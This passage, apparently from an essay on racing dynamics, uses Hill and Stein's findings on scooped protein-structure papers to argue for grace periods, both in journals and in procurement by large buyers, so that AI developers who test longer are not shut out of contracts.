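The data on protein races suggest that such a policy could matter a lot. Hill and Stein find that the loser's citations fall by 21 percent overall, but by only about 4 percent when they compare papers in the same journal. Most of the penalty therefore seems to come from editors turning down results that are no longer new, rather than from readers. A grace period that let the second paper into the journal it would have reached if it hadn't been scooped might remove about four-fifths of the loss in citations. The benefit would probably be smaller across the whole field, since leading journals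 have limited space and would have to turn away other papers to accept all the scooped ones.

Hill and Stein don't measure whether scientists who submit to journals with a grace period have become more careful. Their model also implies that part of the benefit could disappear if the better reward for second place attracts more teams, as it could among AI labs.

A large customer could offer AI developers something similar. A government department or a bank might promise not to sign a long contract until it had considered every system submitted within three months of the first. A developer that spent two extra months on testing would still have a fair chance of winning the contract. The rule would not reduce the advantage of being first with customers who buy immediately. The period would also have to be long enough to protect companies that had nearly finished, without giving others time to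 copy the leader.
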